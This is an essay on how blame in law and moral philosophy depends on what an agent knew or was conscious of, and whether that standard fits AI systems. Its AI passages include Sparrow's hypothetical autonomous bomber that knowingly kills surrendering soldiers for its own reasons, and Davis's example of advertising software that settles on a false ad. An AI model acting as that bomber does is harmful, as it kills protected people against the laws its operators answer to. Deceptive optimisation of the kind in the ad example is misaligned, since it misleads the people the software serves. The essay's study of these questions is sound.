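# Judging people and AI systems by what they knew

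## How law and everyday morality grade blame by knowledge

Culpability is how much blame someone deserves for an act, as distinct from whether they caused the harm. In criminal law and everyday moral judgment, it depends heavily on what the wrongdoer knew at the time. This rule may be called the knowledge standard. Judges and philosophers developed it for people, and prosecutors, courts and ordinary people now have to decide whether it also works for software that chooses its own steps.

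### Four drivers and a model statute

Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. He might have steered at her because he wanted to hurt her. He might have had no wish to hurt her, but been late and driven out of a car park knowing he would hit her because she was standing in the only exit. He might have been reading messages while speeding past a school, aware that someone could step out. Or he might have set off with frost all over the windscreen, without it occurring to him that he could hit anyone. The injury is the same in each case, but most people would blame the first driver most and the last one least.

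The *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute from the American Law Institute, defines four levels of culpability in section 2.02. A person acts purposely when it is his "conscious object" to cause the result, and knowingly when he is aware that the result is "practically certain". He acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently when he "should be aware" of such a risk but fails to perceive it. Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person, so a moment's inattention may not be enough.

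The drafters wrote mainly for legislatures. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that they wanted lawmakers to drop words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, and use only these four terms, which run from most to least culpable. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence.

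The most important distinction on this scale is between recklessness and negligence, because a negligent person is unaware of the risk. If a statute doesn't specify a mental element, the Code requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness. The driver with the frosted windscreen therefore goes free unless lawmakers have specifically made negligence enough for a conviction.

The top of the scale, though, depends on what the person wanted rather than what he knew. The driver who steers at the pedestrian may think he will probably miss. He is then less certain of the harm than the man in the car park, but the Code still ranks him higher because he wanted it. "Knowledge" also has a looser meaning here than in most philosophy, since for most purposes a true belief is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) includes Gideon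 Rosen's example of Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman had no good grounds for believing that it was arsenic, so strictly he didn't know, but he seems no less blameworthy for that.

### Mistakes, wilful blindness and strict liability

Since the Code's four terms describe states of mind, a mistake about the facts can rule them out. A driver who runs over a person he mistook for a cardboard cut-out neither meant to hit a person nor knew he would. Under section 2.04, his mistake is a defence to any offence that requires purpose or knowledge. If he should have looked harder, he may still be guilty of an offence that requires only negligence.

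The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a mistake of this kind in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). In December 1948 a scrap collector named Morissette went hunting on an Air Force practice bombing range in Michigan and hauled away three tons of rusting bomb casings, which he sold for $84. He took them in broad daylight and told investigators that he thought the government had abandoned them. The trial judge would not let the jury consider this belief, and the jury convicted him of stealing and knowingly converting government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a knowing conversion required knowledge of the facts that made the taking wrongful, though not necessarily of the law. A jury could still have disbelieved Morissette, but it might also have taken his openness as a sign that he was telling the truth.

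If ignorance is a defence, people have a reason to stay ignorant. A driver who strongly suspects that someone is lying in the dark lane ahead could switch off his headlights to avoid finding out. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and most American courts treat it as knowledge.

The leading test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, was developing a fryer for an American retail brand. In Hong Kong, it bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB, which carried no US patent markings because it was sold there, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the design was a copy, and he missed SEB's patent. When SEB sued, the Supreme Court had to decide whether Pentalpha knew that the sales it was encouraging infringed a patent.

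Justice Samuel Alito's opinion for the Court requires that the defendant himself think it highly probable that the fact is true, and that he deliberately do something to keep from finding out. Alito thought a jury could easily find both. Pentalpha's president held US patents himself and knew that goods for foreign markets usually lack the markings, and Alito could see no reason to keep the lawyer in the dark except to be able to deny knowledge later. He rejected the appeals court's standard, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, as too weak, since a person can be indifferent without doing anything to stay ignorant. The *Model Penal Code* is easier on prosecutors because they don't have to prove that the person avoided finding out. Under section 2.02(7), awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist.

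Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented. "Willful blindness is not knowledge", he wrote, and he doubted that the two are always equally bad. A lawyer who avoids finding out that his client is lying on the stand, for example, may be less culpable than one who knowingly helps him lie. Kennedy also thought the doctrine was unnecessary, because jurors must often infer knowledge from conduct anyway. Whether or not the doctrine is needed, he seems right that conduct can be evidence of knowledge, since what Pentalpha hid from its lawyer is a good clue to what it believed.

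For strict liability offences, prosecutors need not prove anything about the accused's state of mind. Jackson traced strict liability in America to an 1849 Connecticut case, in which the court held that a tavern keeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard even if he did not know the buyer was one. Massachusetts courts soon ruled the same way on adulterated milk. Jackson explained that the penalties are usually small, a conviction does little damage to a reputation, and the accused can normally prevent the violation with reasonable care. Under the Code, strict liability covers minor "violations", plus offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, that state's version of section 2.02, has a similar exception for violations.

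Jackson also quoted a blunter reason from an 1846 English case about adulterated tobacco. Baron Parke conceded that an innocent man might suffer, but said that if officers had to prove knowledge they "would be very seldom able to do so". So judges and lawmakers have dropped the knowledge standard before, when knowledge was hard to prove and the accused had little to lose.

### Why knowledge should matter

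The usual defence of the knowledge standard starts with control. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a wall button he mistakes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John controlled his finger, but he could not deliberately avoid a harm he knew nothing about.

What people do knowingly also shows what they care about. If John knew that Mary was on the treadmill and pressed the button anyway, he showed how little he cares about her safety. Philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, call this his quality of will. Jackson cited an older version of the idea from Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked."

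Deterrence is another reason to grade blame by knowledge, because a threat of blame can change a decision only if the person can foresee the harm. Jackson made a related point in *Morissette*, writing that the link between a mental element and punishment gave a rational basis for moving from vengeance towards deterrence and reform.

These reasons support somewhat different rules. Deterrence is the weakest argument for requiring actual knowledge, because the threat of a penalty can also make drivers scrape their windscreens so that they see hazards they would otherwise miss. It supports blaming people for what they could have foreseen, not only for what they did foresee. If blame depends on quality of will, people need to know what they are doing, but they don't need to know that it is wrong. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave plainly shows contempt for the slave's interests, even if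 it never occurred to him that slavery might be wrong.

Philosophers disagree most about negligence. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that a person who acts in ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance is his own fault, and that it is his fault only if it resulted from an earlier act he knew to be wrong. If he did the earlier act in ignorance too, the same test applies to that ignorance, and so on. He is to blame only if this eventually leads back to an act he knew to be wrong. For a firm like Pentalpha, which kept its own lawyer uninformed, such an act may well be easy to find. The man with the frosted windscreen may never have knowingly made a bad choice, in which case he is blameless on this view.

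Most philosophers think that this excuses too many people. One group of critics holds that a person can be to blame without any awareness, if he should have known better and had the mental capacity to. Their stock example, from George Sher, is a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children, is delayed by a long dispute at the school, and forgets the dog. She means it no harm and did nothing reckless beforehand, yet many people blame her. The Code's definition of negligence is close to this view, though it judges the lapse by the standard of a reasonable person and does not mention the individual's capacities.

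### Knowing something and being conscious of it

Jackson wrote that courts have adhered to "the central thought that wrongdoing must be conscious to be criminal", and the Code's definitions of purpose and recklessness also use the word "conscious". Taken literally, this language suggests that only knowledge or motives the agent was conscious of count towards blame. This rule, which may be called the consciousness test, is stricter than the knowledge standard.

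The two rules can give different answers even for people. A babysitter who has looked after a child for weeks knows about the child's allergy while she cooks, even if she isn't thinking about it. Zimmerman would say that only a belief she is conscious of at that moment can make her knowingly at fault. His opponents reply that stored beliefs also guide what people do, and that under his rule anyone could escape blame by not thinking about whether an act was wrong.

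"Conscious" is ambiguous. A driver with a toothache is phenomenally conscious of the pain, meaning that there is something it is like for him to feel it. He also has access consciousness of the red light ahead, meaning that he can use that information to report it, reason about it and brake. In people the two usually occur together, and courts have had little need to separate them. The need is greater with a machine, which might be able to use information in these ways without experiencing anything.

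The arguments from control and deterrence seem to require conscious knowledge only in the access sense, because both depend on whether information can change what the agent does. Quality of will is harder to place, because it is unclear whether something that feels nothing can care about anyone. In *Consciousness and Cognitive Mens Rea*, Greenberg (2026) asks in which senses the law should require human defendants to have conscious knowledge (mens rea is the mental element of a crime). He thinks that in some senses it clearly should not, but that in one sense it should, which is that the defendant must have immediate and authoritative knowledge of his own mental state. This is close to access consciousness but more demanding, since information could guide an agent's behaviour without the agent being an authority on its own beliefs.

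### When no one is driving

*Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability and AI for practising lawyers, describes a case in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the part of the car company. They instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device and later pleaded guilty. The ordinary grades of blame fitted the driver well enough, but nobody tried to apply them to the software.

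The AI systems now in wide use do much more than steer. A language model is a program that engineers train on enormous amounts of text, adjusting up to trillions of internal numbers until it can continue a passage plausibly. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run commands on a computer. The model produces a command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next command. No person has to choose the individual steps. Many models also write out a chain of thought, in which they work through the problem before they answer or act. Developers can often read this text, while a jury has no comparable record of a defendant's reasoning.

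No AI system is a legal person. The *Model Penal Code* applies to human beings and, where relevant, to corporations and unincorporated associations, and courts can currently hold liable only the people and companies involved with an AI system. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after a chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

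Criminal cases are harder because prosecutors usually have to prove what someone knew. According to Just Security, the unpredictability of AI systems arguably protects the people who build them, who can say they did not foresee the harm. This may leave a victim but no obvious person to punish, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Whether anyone should blame the AI system itself depends first on whether blame requires conscious knowledge, and in which sense of "conscious". An agent that has a fact available and acts on it might satisfy the knowledge standard but not the consciousness requirement. It is also hard to prove what an AI system knows. Jurors infer what a driver knew from what he did and said, drawing on a lifetime's experience of other people. They have no comparable experience to draw on when judging a language model, even if they can read its chain of thought. When people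 and AI systems act together, each may hold only part of the relevant knowledge, so someone has to decide how to divide the blame and whether a company knew what a user typed into its chatbot.

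## The gamer who forgot: blame for motives a person is not aware of

In his essay *Algorithmic Intent*, the blogger Zack Davis retells the story of a player who found a loophole in an online game and told their teammates not to mention it to the administrators. When the player later exploited the loophole, the administrators accused them of cheating. The player was outraged and sincerely protested that they couldn't have known the administrators would object. The player remembered only afterwards what they had told their teammates. Davis thinks the player must have known at the start that the administrators wouldn't allow it, because otherwise there was no reason to keep it quiet.

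The player probably knew something on the day they found the loophole, though perhaps less than Davis supposes. Someone who expects the administrators to fix a loophole has a reason to hide it even if using it breaks no rule. It is harder to say what the player knew on the day they used it. They may have lost the memory completely, or they may still have had it, as the babysitter still knows about the allergy while she is thinking about something else. Or they may have failed to remember because they wanted to win and remembering would have got in the way.

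Timing matters in criminal law too. In *Connecting Mens Rea and Actus Reus*, Sugarman (2026) identifies three conflicting theories of how a guilty mind must connect with the prohibited act. One of them, contemporaneity theory, requires the two to overlap in time. A court that followed it would have to decide whether a memory the player wasn't using, and perhaps couldn't recall, still counted as knowledge when the player acted, because having known at the start would not be enough.

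### The case for the consciousness test

Under the consciousness test it doesn't count, and the player is innocent of cheating. The philosopher Neil Levy gives the most thorough defence of this view in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). He argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of at least some of the facts that make it good or bad. To be conscious of a fact in his sense, they must be able to recall it easily, without a leading question, and it must be shaping what they do at the time. They don't have to feel anything in particular.

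Both conditions matter. Levy imagines a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to see friends that evening. While dressing, she picks out the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Some part of her mind seems to have registered the date, since it affected her choice of necklace, but she has walked past wedding photographs all week without remembering. Levy thinks the date's influence on her choice isn't enough to make her responsible for forgetting.

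Levy's argument relies on the global workspace theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems, for planning, speech, memory and so on, and information becomes conscious when it is available to a wide range of them at once. Levy argues that a person can check information against everything else they believe and value only when it is conscious. Without that check, people can still do complicated things, but only in rigid ways they have practised many times, like a driver changing gear.

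The extreme case is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian with a history of sleepwalking. One night in May 1987 he got up, drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' house, attacked his father-in-law and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He had got on well with both of them. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal. On Levy's account, Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person who was begging him to stop, so what he cared about could not keep him from doing it.

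Few people want to blame a sleepwalker, so Levy's argument is harder to defend when it is applied to people who are awake. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, describes how Levy applies it to an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen in which people rated a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other had the opposite profile. People rated the man as better qualified whichever profile he had, and they decided that his strength was the one the job needed.

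Levy agrees that this was a sexist choice. But if the raters were conscious only of the reason they had made up, that was the only reason they could compare with their values. He assumes they would have rejected the real reason if they had noticed it, and concludes that the sexism didn't express who they were and that they had no control over it. Most theories of responsibility are based either on whether an act expresses who a person is or on whether the person had control over it, so he thinks most of them lead to the consciousness test, whether or not their supporters accept it.

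Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible than We Think*, objects to Levy that unconscious influences are everywhere. Levy replies that people can be unaware of an influence and still know what they are doing. In one experiment, trainee priests on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. The hurried ones may not have realised how much the hurry affected them, but they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help, so Levy can still hold them responsible.

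He accepts that his view excuses more people than we usually do. He doesn't see this as much of a problem, because he believes, for separate reasons to do with luck, that nobody ever truly deserves blame. Readers who disagree with him about luck have more reason to worry about whom the test excuses.

Levy's account would probably excuse the player. An accusation of cheating is a strong reminder, and the player still didn't remember, so the information was not easy to recall. Levy could blame the player for consciously telling the teammates to keep quiet, but not for cheating later.

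### Responsibility without awareness

In *Who Knew?*, George Sher (2009) calls this kind of view the searchlight view, because it makes people responsible only for what their awareness lights up. He thinks it excuses far too much. In one of his examples, Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics and shoots her son, thinking he is a burglar. In another, Julian is thinking about his girlfriend and steers a ferry onto rocks marked on his chart. Neither was aware of doing anything wrong, but Sher expects us to hold both responsible.

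He explains the searchlight view's appeal partly by saying that people confuse two points of view. When I am deciding what to do, I can only use what I am aware of, but someone judging me afterwards can also see what I should have noticed.

Sher needs a reason to think that the mistake was Joliet's own, because saying that she should have known better only adds another rule that she broke without realising it. He finds that reason in the causes of her ignorance. On his view, people are responsible for a wrong they were unaware of if they had evidence that it was wrong, missing that evidence fell below a standard that applied to them, and they missed it because of the attitudes and traits that make them who they are. Joliet is responsible because her tendency to panic is part of her character.

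The player's own instruction to the teammates was excellent evidence. Sher can blame the player if they forgot it because they badly wanted to win, but probably not if they forgot it because of a fever. A reviewer of *Who Knew?* worries that examples like these are too blunt, since "responsible" might mean that Julian should lose his licence or that his friends should think less of him. The same problem comes up with the player, because administrators can reasonably reverse a win without deciding whether the winner is a cheat.

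Supporters of the consciousness test can reply to cases of forgetting as Zimmerman and Rosen do, by tracing the blame back to an earlier conscious choice. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (King and Carruthers, 2022) gives two reasons why this often fails. Suppose I forget a friend's birthday, and you blame me for not having put it in my calendar. I probably forgot to do that too, so you have to explain why I'm to blame for the earlier lapse. Even if you find a conscious choice, it is often much less serious than what you wanted to blame me for. Deciding to take the dog on errands on a hot day, for instance, isn't nearly as bad as leaving it in the car.

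Tracing blame back to an earlier choice runs into the same difficulty with the player as with the dog, even though it should work unusually well here because the player's choice was conscious. Asking some teammates to keep a secret is a bit underhand, but the administrators were angry about something worse.

King and Carruthers also think that Levy is wrong about how unconscious information works. They accept the global workspace theory but ask how information gets into the workspace. At a party, you can be absorbed in one conversation and still hear your name in another. Your brain must have been monitoring the other conversations and comparing them with what matters to you. They argue that this comparison is a kind of evaluation. The woman who forgot her anniversary may have seen the date on her calendar and unconsciously treated it as less important than arranging to meet her friends.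 Her husband could then complain that she didn't care enough, and he might be right.

This also gives them a different explanation of the Parks case. Deep sleep had shut down the parts of his brain that evaluate and decide, so his actions reflected nothing about him. In people who forget things while awake, those parts are working.

If King and Carruthers are right, the main question is which attitudes belong to the person. Levy's *The importance of awareness* identifies a person's values with attitudes she is conscious of. King and Carruthers think that what someone unconsciously ignores can also show what she values. That seems right about people who always forget their spouse's plans and never their own. It is much less convincing for a single lapse, and King and Carruthers are cautious about such cases. Someone with an exhausting job might miss an anniversary without caring any less about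 it. They apply the idea, with obvious discomfort, to parents who forget a child in a hot car, but add that we usually can't tell whether the thought of the child's danger ever came up. If it never did, forgetting shows nothing about what the parent valued.

They claim only that blame doesn't require consciousness, and they do think consciousness often makes a person more blameworthy. Someone who works out exactly which words will hurt most is more to blame than someone who snaps the same words after a hard day.

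### Knowing your own mind

Greenberg's condition, that a defendant must have immediate and authoritative knowledge of his own state of mind, falls somewhere in between. Philosophers usually call self-knowledge immediate if the person doesn't have to work it out from evidence. For example, I don't need to watch myself pick up an umbrella to find out that I think it's raining. They call self-knowledge authoritative if the person's word about their own mind carries special weight.

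On a natural reading, the babysitter passes this test because, if someone asks, she can say at once that she knows about the allergy. The player fails it because they had to reconstruct what they once knew from what they had told their teammates, much as an administrator might have done by reading the team's messages.

The player could fail the test and still be negligent, since Greenberg's condition covers only knowledge, belief and awareness. In another paper, *Awareness and the recklessness/negligence distinction*, Greenberg argues that the law is right to separate recklessness from negligence by asking whether the defendant was aware of the risk. He is answering the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who would draw the line without relying on awareness. King and Carruthers also doubt that awareness is the right way to draw it. If knowledge of a risk becomes active in someone's mind and he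 unconsciously dismisses it as unimportant, they think he is worse than negligent, though perhaps not as bad as a person who dismisses it consciously.

Greenberg's rule seems sensible for serious crimes, where courts should be slow to convict people based on knowledge they couldn't have told anyone they had. But the rule relies on self-knowledge, and people are least reliable about themselves when they have something to hide.

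### Judging intent by what behaviour achieves

Davis prefers to start from behaviour rather than from what people can say about themselves. He first argues that something must cause people to talk about their experiences, and that it would be a bizarre coincidence if consciousness had nothing to do with it. He then applies the same reasoning to intent. If someone keeps choosing actions that lead to one kind of result, that isn't a coincidence either, and whatever else intent may be, it is what causes the pattern.

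He suggests two signs of it. You can predict what someone will do more easily by assuming a goal than by modelling every detail of how they work, and they still reach the goal when something interferes. If a woman is sorting her bookshelf and you mix up the books while she is out of the room, she'll come back and sort them again. An ordinary sorting program generally won't detect the change.

Neither sign depends on what the person feels, so Davis can apply both to hidden motives. He describes a father who tries to talk calmly with his teenage son but keeps losing his temper and making threats. The father tends to lose control precisely when being calm isn't getting him what he wants, and threats are a way of getting it, though he may honestly see each outburst as a lapse. By contrast, someone who adds 143 and 28 and gets 161 gains nothing from the wrong answer and corrects it once you point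 it out.

Davis calls this "algorithmic intent", a kind of functional intent judged by what a system does, with no claim about what it feels like to be that system. He compares it to calling ice a form of water, which stretches the word "water" without making it useless. He rejects labels like "quasi-intent". Some fireflies imitate the mating signals of other species and eat the males that turn up, and he sees no reason not to call that deception. If a company's software produced many versions of an advertisement and kept the one that sold best, and that version was false, he would not accept the company's excuse that no human consciously meant to deceive anyone.

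One commenter objected that this makes the word far too broad. A man with pale skin gets more vitamin D from sunlight, but he doesn't intend to, and may never have heard of vitamin D. Another commenter answered with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining something's behaviour by treating it as having goals. We should talk of intent only when that makes the behaviour much simpler to describe. Talking of intent helps with the angry father but adds nothing to an ordinary biological account of skin colour.

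The answer works for skin colour, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame. The firefly passes Dennett's test, and nobody thinks it is wicked. We can use an account of intent that covers fireflies, fathers and advertising software to work out what they are aiming at, but we would still need another reason to hold any of them responsible.

The other main objection is that people will use the idea to make accusations nobody can refute. If I say I believed what I told you, you can reply that I was lying unconsciously. Davis raises this problem himself and thinks it is probably real, but he says his job is to find the simplest description, whatever its social effects. Commenters protested that simplicity isn't the only thing that makes a definition good. They have a point, especially if people will use the definition to help decide whom to punish.

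His own examples suggest a partial answer, though. A lapse that serves a hidden motive should turn up when it helps the person and not when it hurts them. The accusation therefore looks stronger if the player forgets only inconvenient rules than if they also forget rules that would have won them points. The request for secrecy is decent evidence that the player wanted to keep the administrators from interfering, but the story contains only one lapse of memory, and one convenient lapse might easily be an accident.

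### How people judge unconscious bias

Ordinary moral judgment gives the consciousness test some support. *Do Theories of Implicit Race Bias Change Moral Judgments?* (Cameron, Payne and Knobe, 2010) reports two experiments, each with 92 psychology students at the University of North Carolina. Every student read about a white decision-maker who believes in racial equality but sometimes treats African Americans unfairly. In one version, John is in charge of promotions at a company.

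The researchers randomly varied the explanation. Some students read that John had a subconscious dislike of African Americans that he didn't know about and would have rejected if he had known. Others read that he knew about his dislike and disagreed with it, but found it hard to control. A third group read only that he sometimes discriminated and that he said he believed in equality. The students then rated, on five-point scales, how morally responsible he was and how much he deserved blame and punishment.

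Students held John less responsible when he was unaware of his bias than when he was aware of it but struggled to control it (p = .03 in the first experiment and .04 in the second). Students who read that he was aware but struggling gave ratings that weren't significantly different from those of students who read no explanation (p = .80 and .18). The explanation accounted for about 13% of the variation in responsibility ratings in the first experiment and 19% in the second, so much of the disagreement between students came from other factors.

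It is less clear why awareness mattered. In the second experiment, students rated John's control over his bias at 3.03 out of 5 when he was unaware of it and 3.77 when he was aware, even though the story about the aware John said that he found it hard to control. They were also less angry with the unaware John. They may have excused him because they thought he couldn't help it, or they may have first decided that he was less to blame and then judged that he had less control. The data fit both orders about equally well, and Cameron and colleagues don't claim to know which is right.

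Shepherd (2015), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, found something similar using a story in which Jim punches Larry. People thought Jim acted much more freely if he was conscious of Larry before he hit him. Whether the punch was in character made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the view that responsibility is mainly about expressing one's values. People still held Jim somewhat responsible when he wasn't conscious of Larry.

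So people seem to treat a lack of awareness as a reason to blame someone less, which is weaker than the consciousness test. They may not all do so to the same degree. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that the weight people give to states of mind varies between cultures, and between judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment. John is also a more sympathetic character than the player. He never knew about his bias and gained nothing from it, whereas the player once knew enough to ask for secrecy and then profited from forgetting.

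### The advantage of not noticing

If the administrators adopted the consciousness test, they would ban a player who remembered that the loophole was off limits and spare one who had forgotten, so players would benefit from forgetting. The rule on wilful blindness wouldn't help much, because it targets people who deliberately avoid finding out, and our player may never have decided to forget anything.

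This can happen without anyone planning it. Davis draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who, together with Kevin Simler, argues that people often hide their motives even from themselves. Someone who sincerely believes in his own innocence doesn't have to keep track of a lie. If sincerity is also a complete defence, people who lose track of awkward facts will do better than people who remember them. A company that lets software pick its advertisements and never asks why the winning one sells so well would benefit in the same way.

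Levy could reply that it is still unfair to punish people for facts they couldn't recall, and that a bad incentive doesn't make them guilty. That is a serious reply if the player really couldn't remember. But if King and Carruthers are right that what we remember depends partly on what we care about, a penalty for forgetting could make people remember more. Players who expect to lose their winnings even if they forget have a reason to write down their promises, or to ask the administrators before using a loophole.

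Punishing negligence would therefore remove some of the advantage, but it would also penalise a few honest lapses. Some of the advantage would remain because negligence carries less blame than knowledge, so a player who forgets would still receive a lighter punishment than one who remembers.

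## Sparrow's autonomous bomber: blaming an agent that may have no experience

The player who forgot about the loophole was a person, who could feel outraged and perhaps ashamed. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asks about a wrongdoer that may feel nothing. In his example, an uncrewed aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender.

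Sparrow rules out the usual excuses. The targeting system worked, nobody gave confused orders, and the AI had full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences. It also had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or that killing them would frighten other troops. None of these reasons would justify the bombing, and a human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

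The bomber therefore meets the knowledge standard about as fully as anything could, so if we still hesitate to blame it, the reason can't be that it didn't know what it was doing. In a real case, investigators would first have to find out what the system knew.

Real weapons in 2007 were much simpler. The US Air Force was developing a small turbine-powered munition that would search 33 square miles for targets and choose between three warhead settings. Sparrow thought existing weapons were still similar enough to artillery that they raised no new problem. The manager of the US Army's main robotics project also assured him that a human would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow expected this safeguard to disappear because air combat was becoming too fast for people, enemies could jam radio links, and a country that kept humans in charge would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't.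 Human approval may not help much anyway if a pilot fires at an icon because software has labelled it hostile.

Sparrow cares about responsibility because he thinks a just war depends on it. In his view, if nobody has to answer for killing enemy soldiers, we are treating them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault. But he thinks it is wrong to use a type of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills.

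### Programmer, commander, machine

If the programmers were negligent, they are clearly to blame. But programmers who weren't negligent may have warned the air force that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the air force accepted that risk. The system also learns from experience, so its choices may depend as much on what has happened since it left the factory as on its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

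Armed forces generally prefer to blame the officer who sends the weapon out, as they would if an artillery shell landed in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable. But the supposed appeal of an autonomous weapon is that it chooses targets well. If the aircraft really made the choice, he argues, it would be unfair to punish the officer for a decision the officer could not control.

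The remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. We could imagine docking its wages, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroying it. Sparrow doubts that any of this would be punishment, because he assumes that punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer, and in a way we take seriously. If we later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged this one. He believes that no machine will ever meet this condition. If one did, it would be a moral person, and we would have to care about its death as much as a human soldier's.

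If Sparrow is right about the programmer, the commander and the machine, the bombing leaves a responsibility gap, meaning that someone seems blameworthy for the harm although no person or machine meets the conditions for blame. Andreas Matthias used the phrase in the title of a 2004 paper on "learning automata", and the programmers in this case are also excused because the machine learns. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, several writers, including Matthias, have discussed the objection that there would be nobody left to punish, but Sparrow developed it most fully.

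Sparrow's argument about the humans relies on the strong claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This doesn't seem true even of people. If a nightclub owner hires a doorman he knows to be violent, and the doorman beats up a customer, we can blame both of them, even though the doorman acted freely.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers raises the same doubt. Child soldiers make real choices in battle, so the adults who send them don't fully control them, but the children are too young to be held responsible for what they do. He concludes that it is hard to say who is responsible for the deaths they cause. Yet most of us would blame a man who gave a ten-year-old a rifle and sent the child into a village, and we would probably blame the man more because the child was too young to be responsible.

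### Does responsibility require the ability to suffer?

The argument about the aircraft itself has three premises. Being responsible for a wrong means being a fitting target, at least in principle, for blame and punishment. Punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and blame does so more mildly, through guilt or shame. Something without phenomenal consciousness cannot suffer or feel guilt. It therefore cannot be responsible for anything.

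The words "in principle" cover criminals who die or are never caught, since someone could have blamed them if things had gone differently. The premise about suffering is easier to question. Suppose you confront a man who has betrayed you, and he agrees with everything you say and promises to behave better, but feels nothing. You might wonder whether blaming him had any point, when you could simply have told him what he had done wrong, but that wouldn't show that he wasn't responsible for the betrayal.

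Sparrow acknowledges that what counts as punishment depends on one's theory of it, and that he assumes suffering is essential to it. Someone who punishes only to prevent future harm could be satisfied if the aircraft changed its behaviour. It might be more natural to call that repair than punishment, but then we need a reason why responsibility should require punishment when repair would be enough.

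Another argument for requiring consciousness for blame doesn't involve punishment. People know from experience what pain and kindness are like, and this helps them see why moral rules are worth following. A care robot that felt nothing could follow a rule against neglecting patients, or break it through a malfunction, without understanding why neglect is bad. On this view, the robot couldn't be to blame for neglecting someone because it could never have acted for a moral reason.

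The legal theorist Jaap Hage, who draws on Daniel Dennett, denies that experience makes a difference to responsibility. He argues that physical events have physical causes and that there is no evidence that feelings as such affect what anyone does. If so, an advanced machine and a person don't differ in any way that could make only the person responsible. Hage thinks we attribute responsibility to each other rather than discover it in the world, and that this practice is justified if it has good effects. Holding machines responsible might also have good effects, for example if a program took its possible liability into account before acting. Dennett adds that there is no deeper kind of responsibility worth caring about, so if it were useful to hold machines responsible, they would be responsible.

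These steps are hard to defend together. Because science has found no role for feelings in blame, Hage wants us to abandon the strong moral intuition that they matter to it. But science also doesn't support the principle that we should blame whoever it is useful to blame. His argument from lack of evidence also seems to count against the existence of feelings, and if nobody felt anything, it is hard to see what would make one outcome better than another.

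Usefulness also seems to be the wrong test of responsibility. When we ask whether someone is responsible, we look at what happened up to the time of the act, not at what blaming them would achieve. A father might get the living room tidied by blaming the wrong child for the mess, but that wouldn't make the child responsible.

### A moral agent with no experience at all

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on good effects. Sher and others had already argued that people can be responsible for wrongs they weren't conscious of committing. Many philosophers also think that a company can be a moral agent even though the company itself has no experiences. But the people in Sher's examples are conscious beings, and so are a company's employees. Semler wants to show that something could be a moral agent without any consciousness in it.

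She imagines engineers who can give a robot any ability except phenomenal consciousness. She accepts that the robot would need access consciousness, so it could use what it knew in reasoning and action. She argues that it could act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, all of which moral agents need.

People do many things without consciously experiencing them. Drivers don't notice every time they press the brake. A woman packs her passport for Zurich because she believes Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like to believe that. Semler thinks desires and intentions can work the same way. A robot that had never felt pain could still have the concept of pain, knowing that people in pain want relief and that causing pain is bad. It could help a stranger because it believed helping was right and wanted to do what was right. It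 would have acted differently if the facts had given it a moral reason to do something else.

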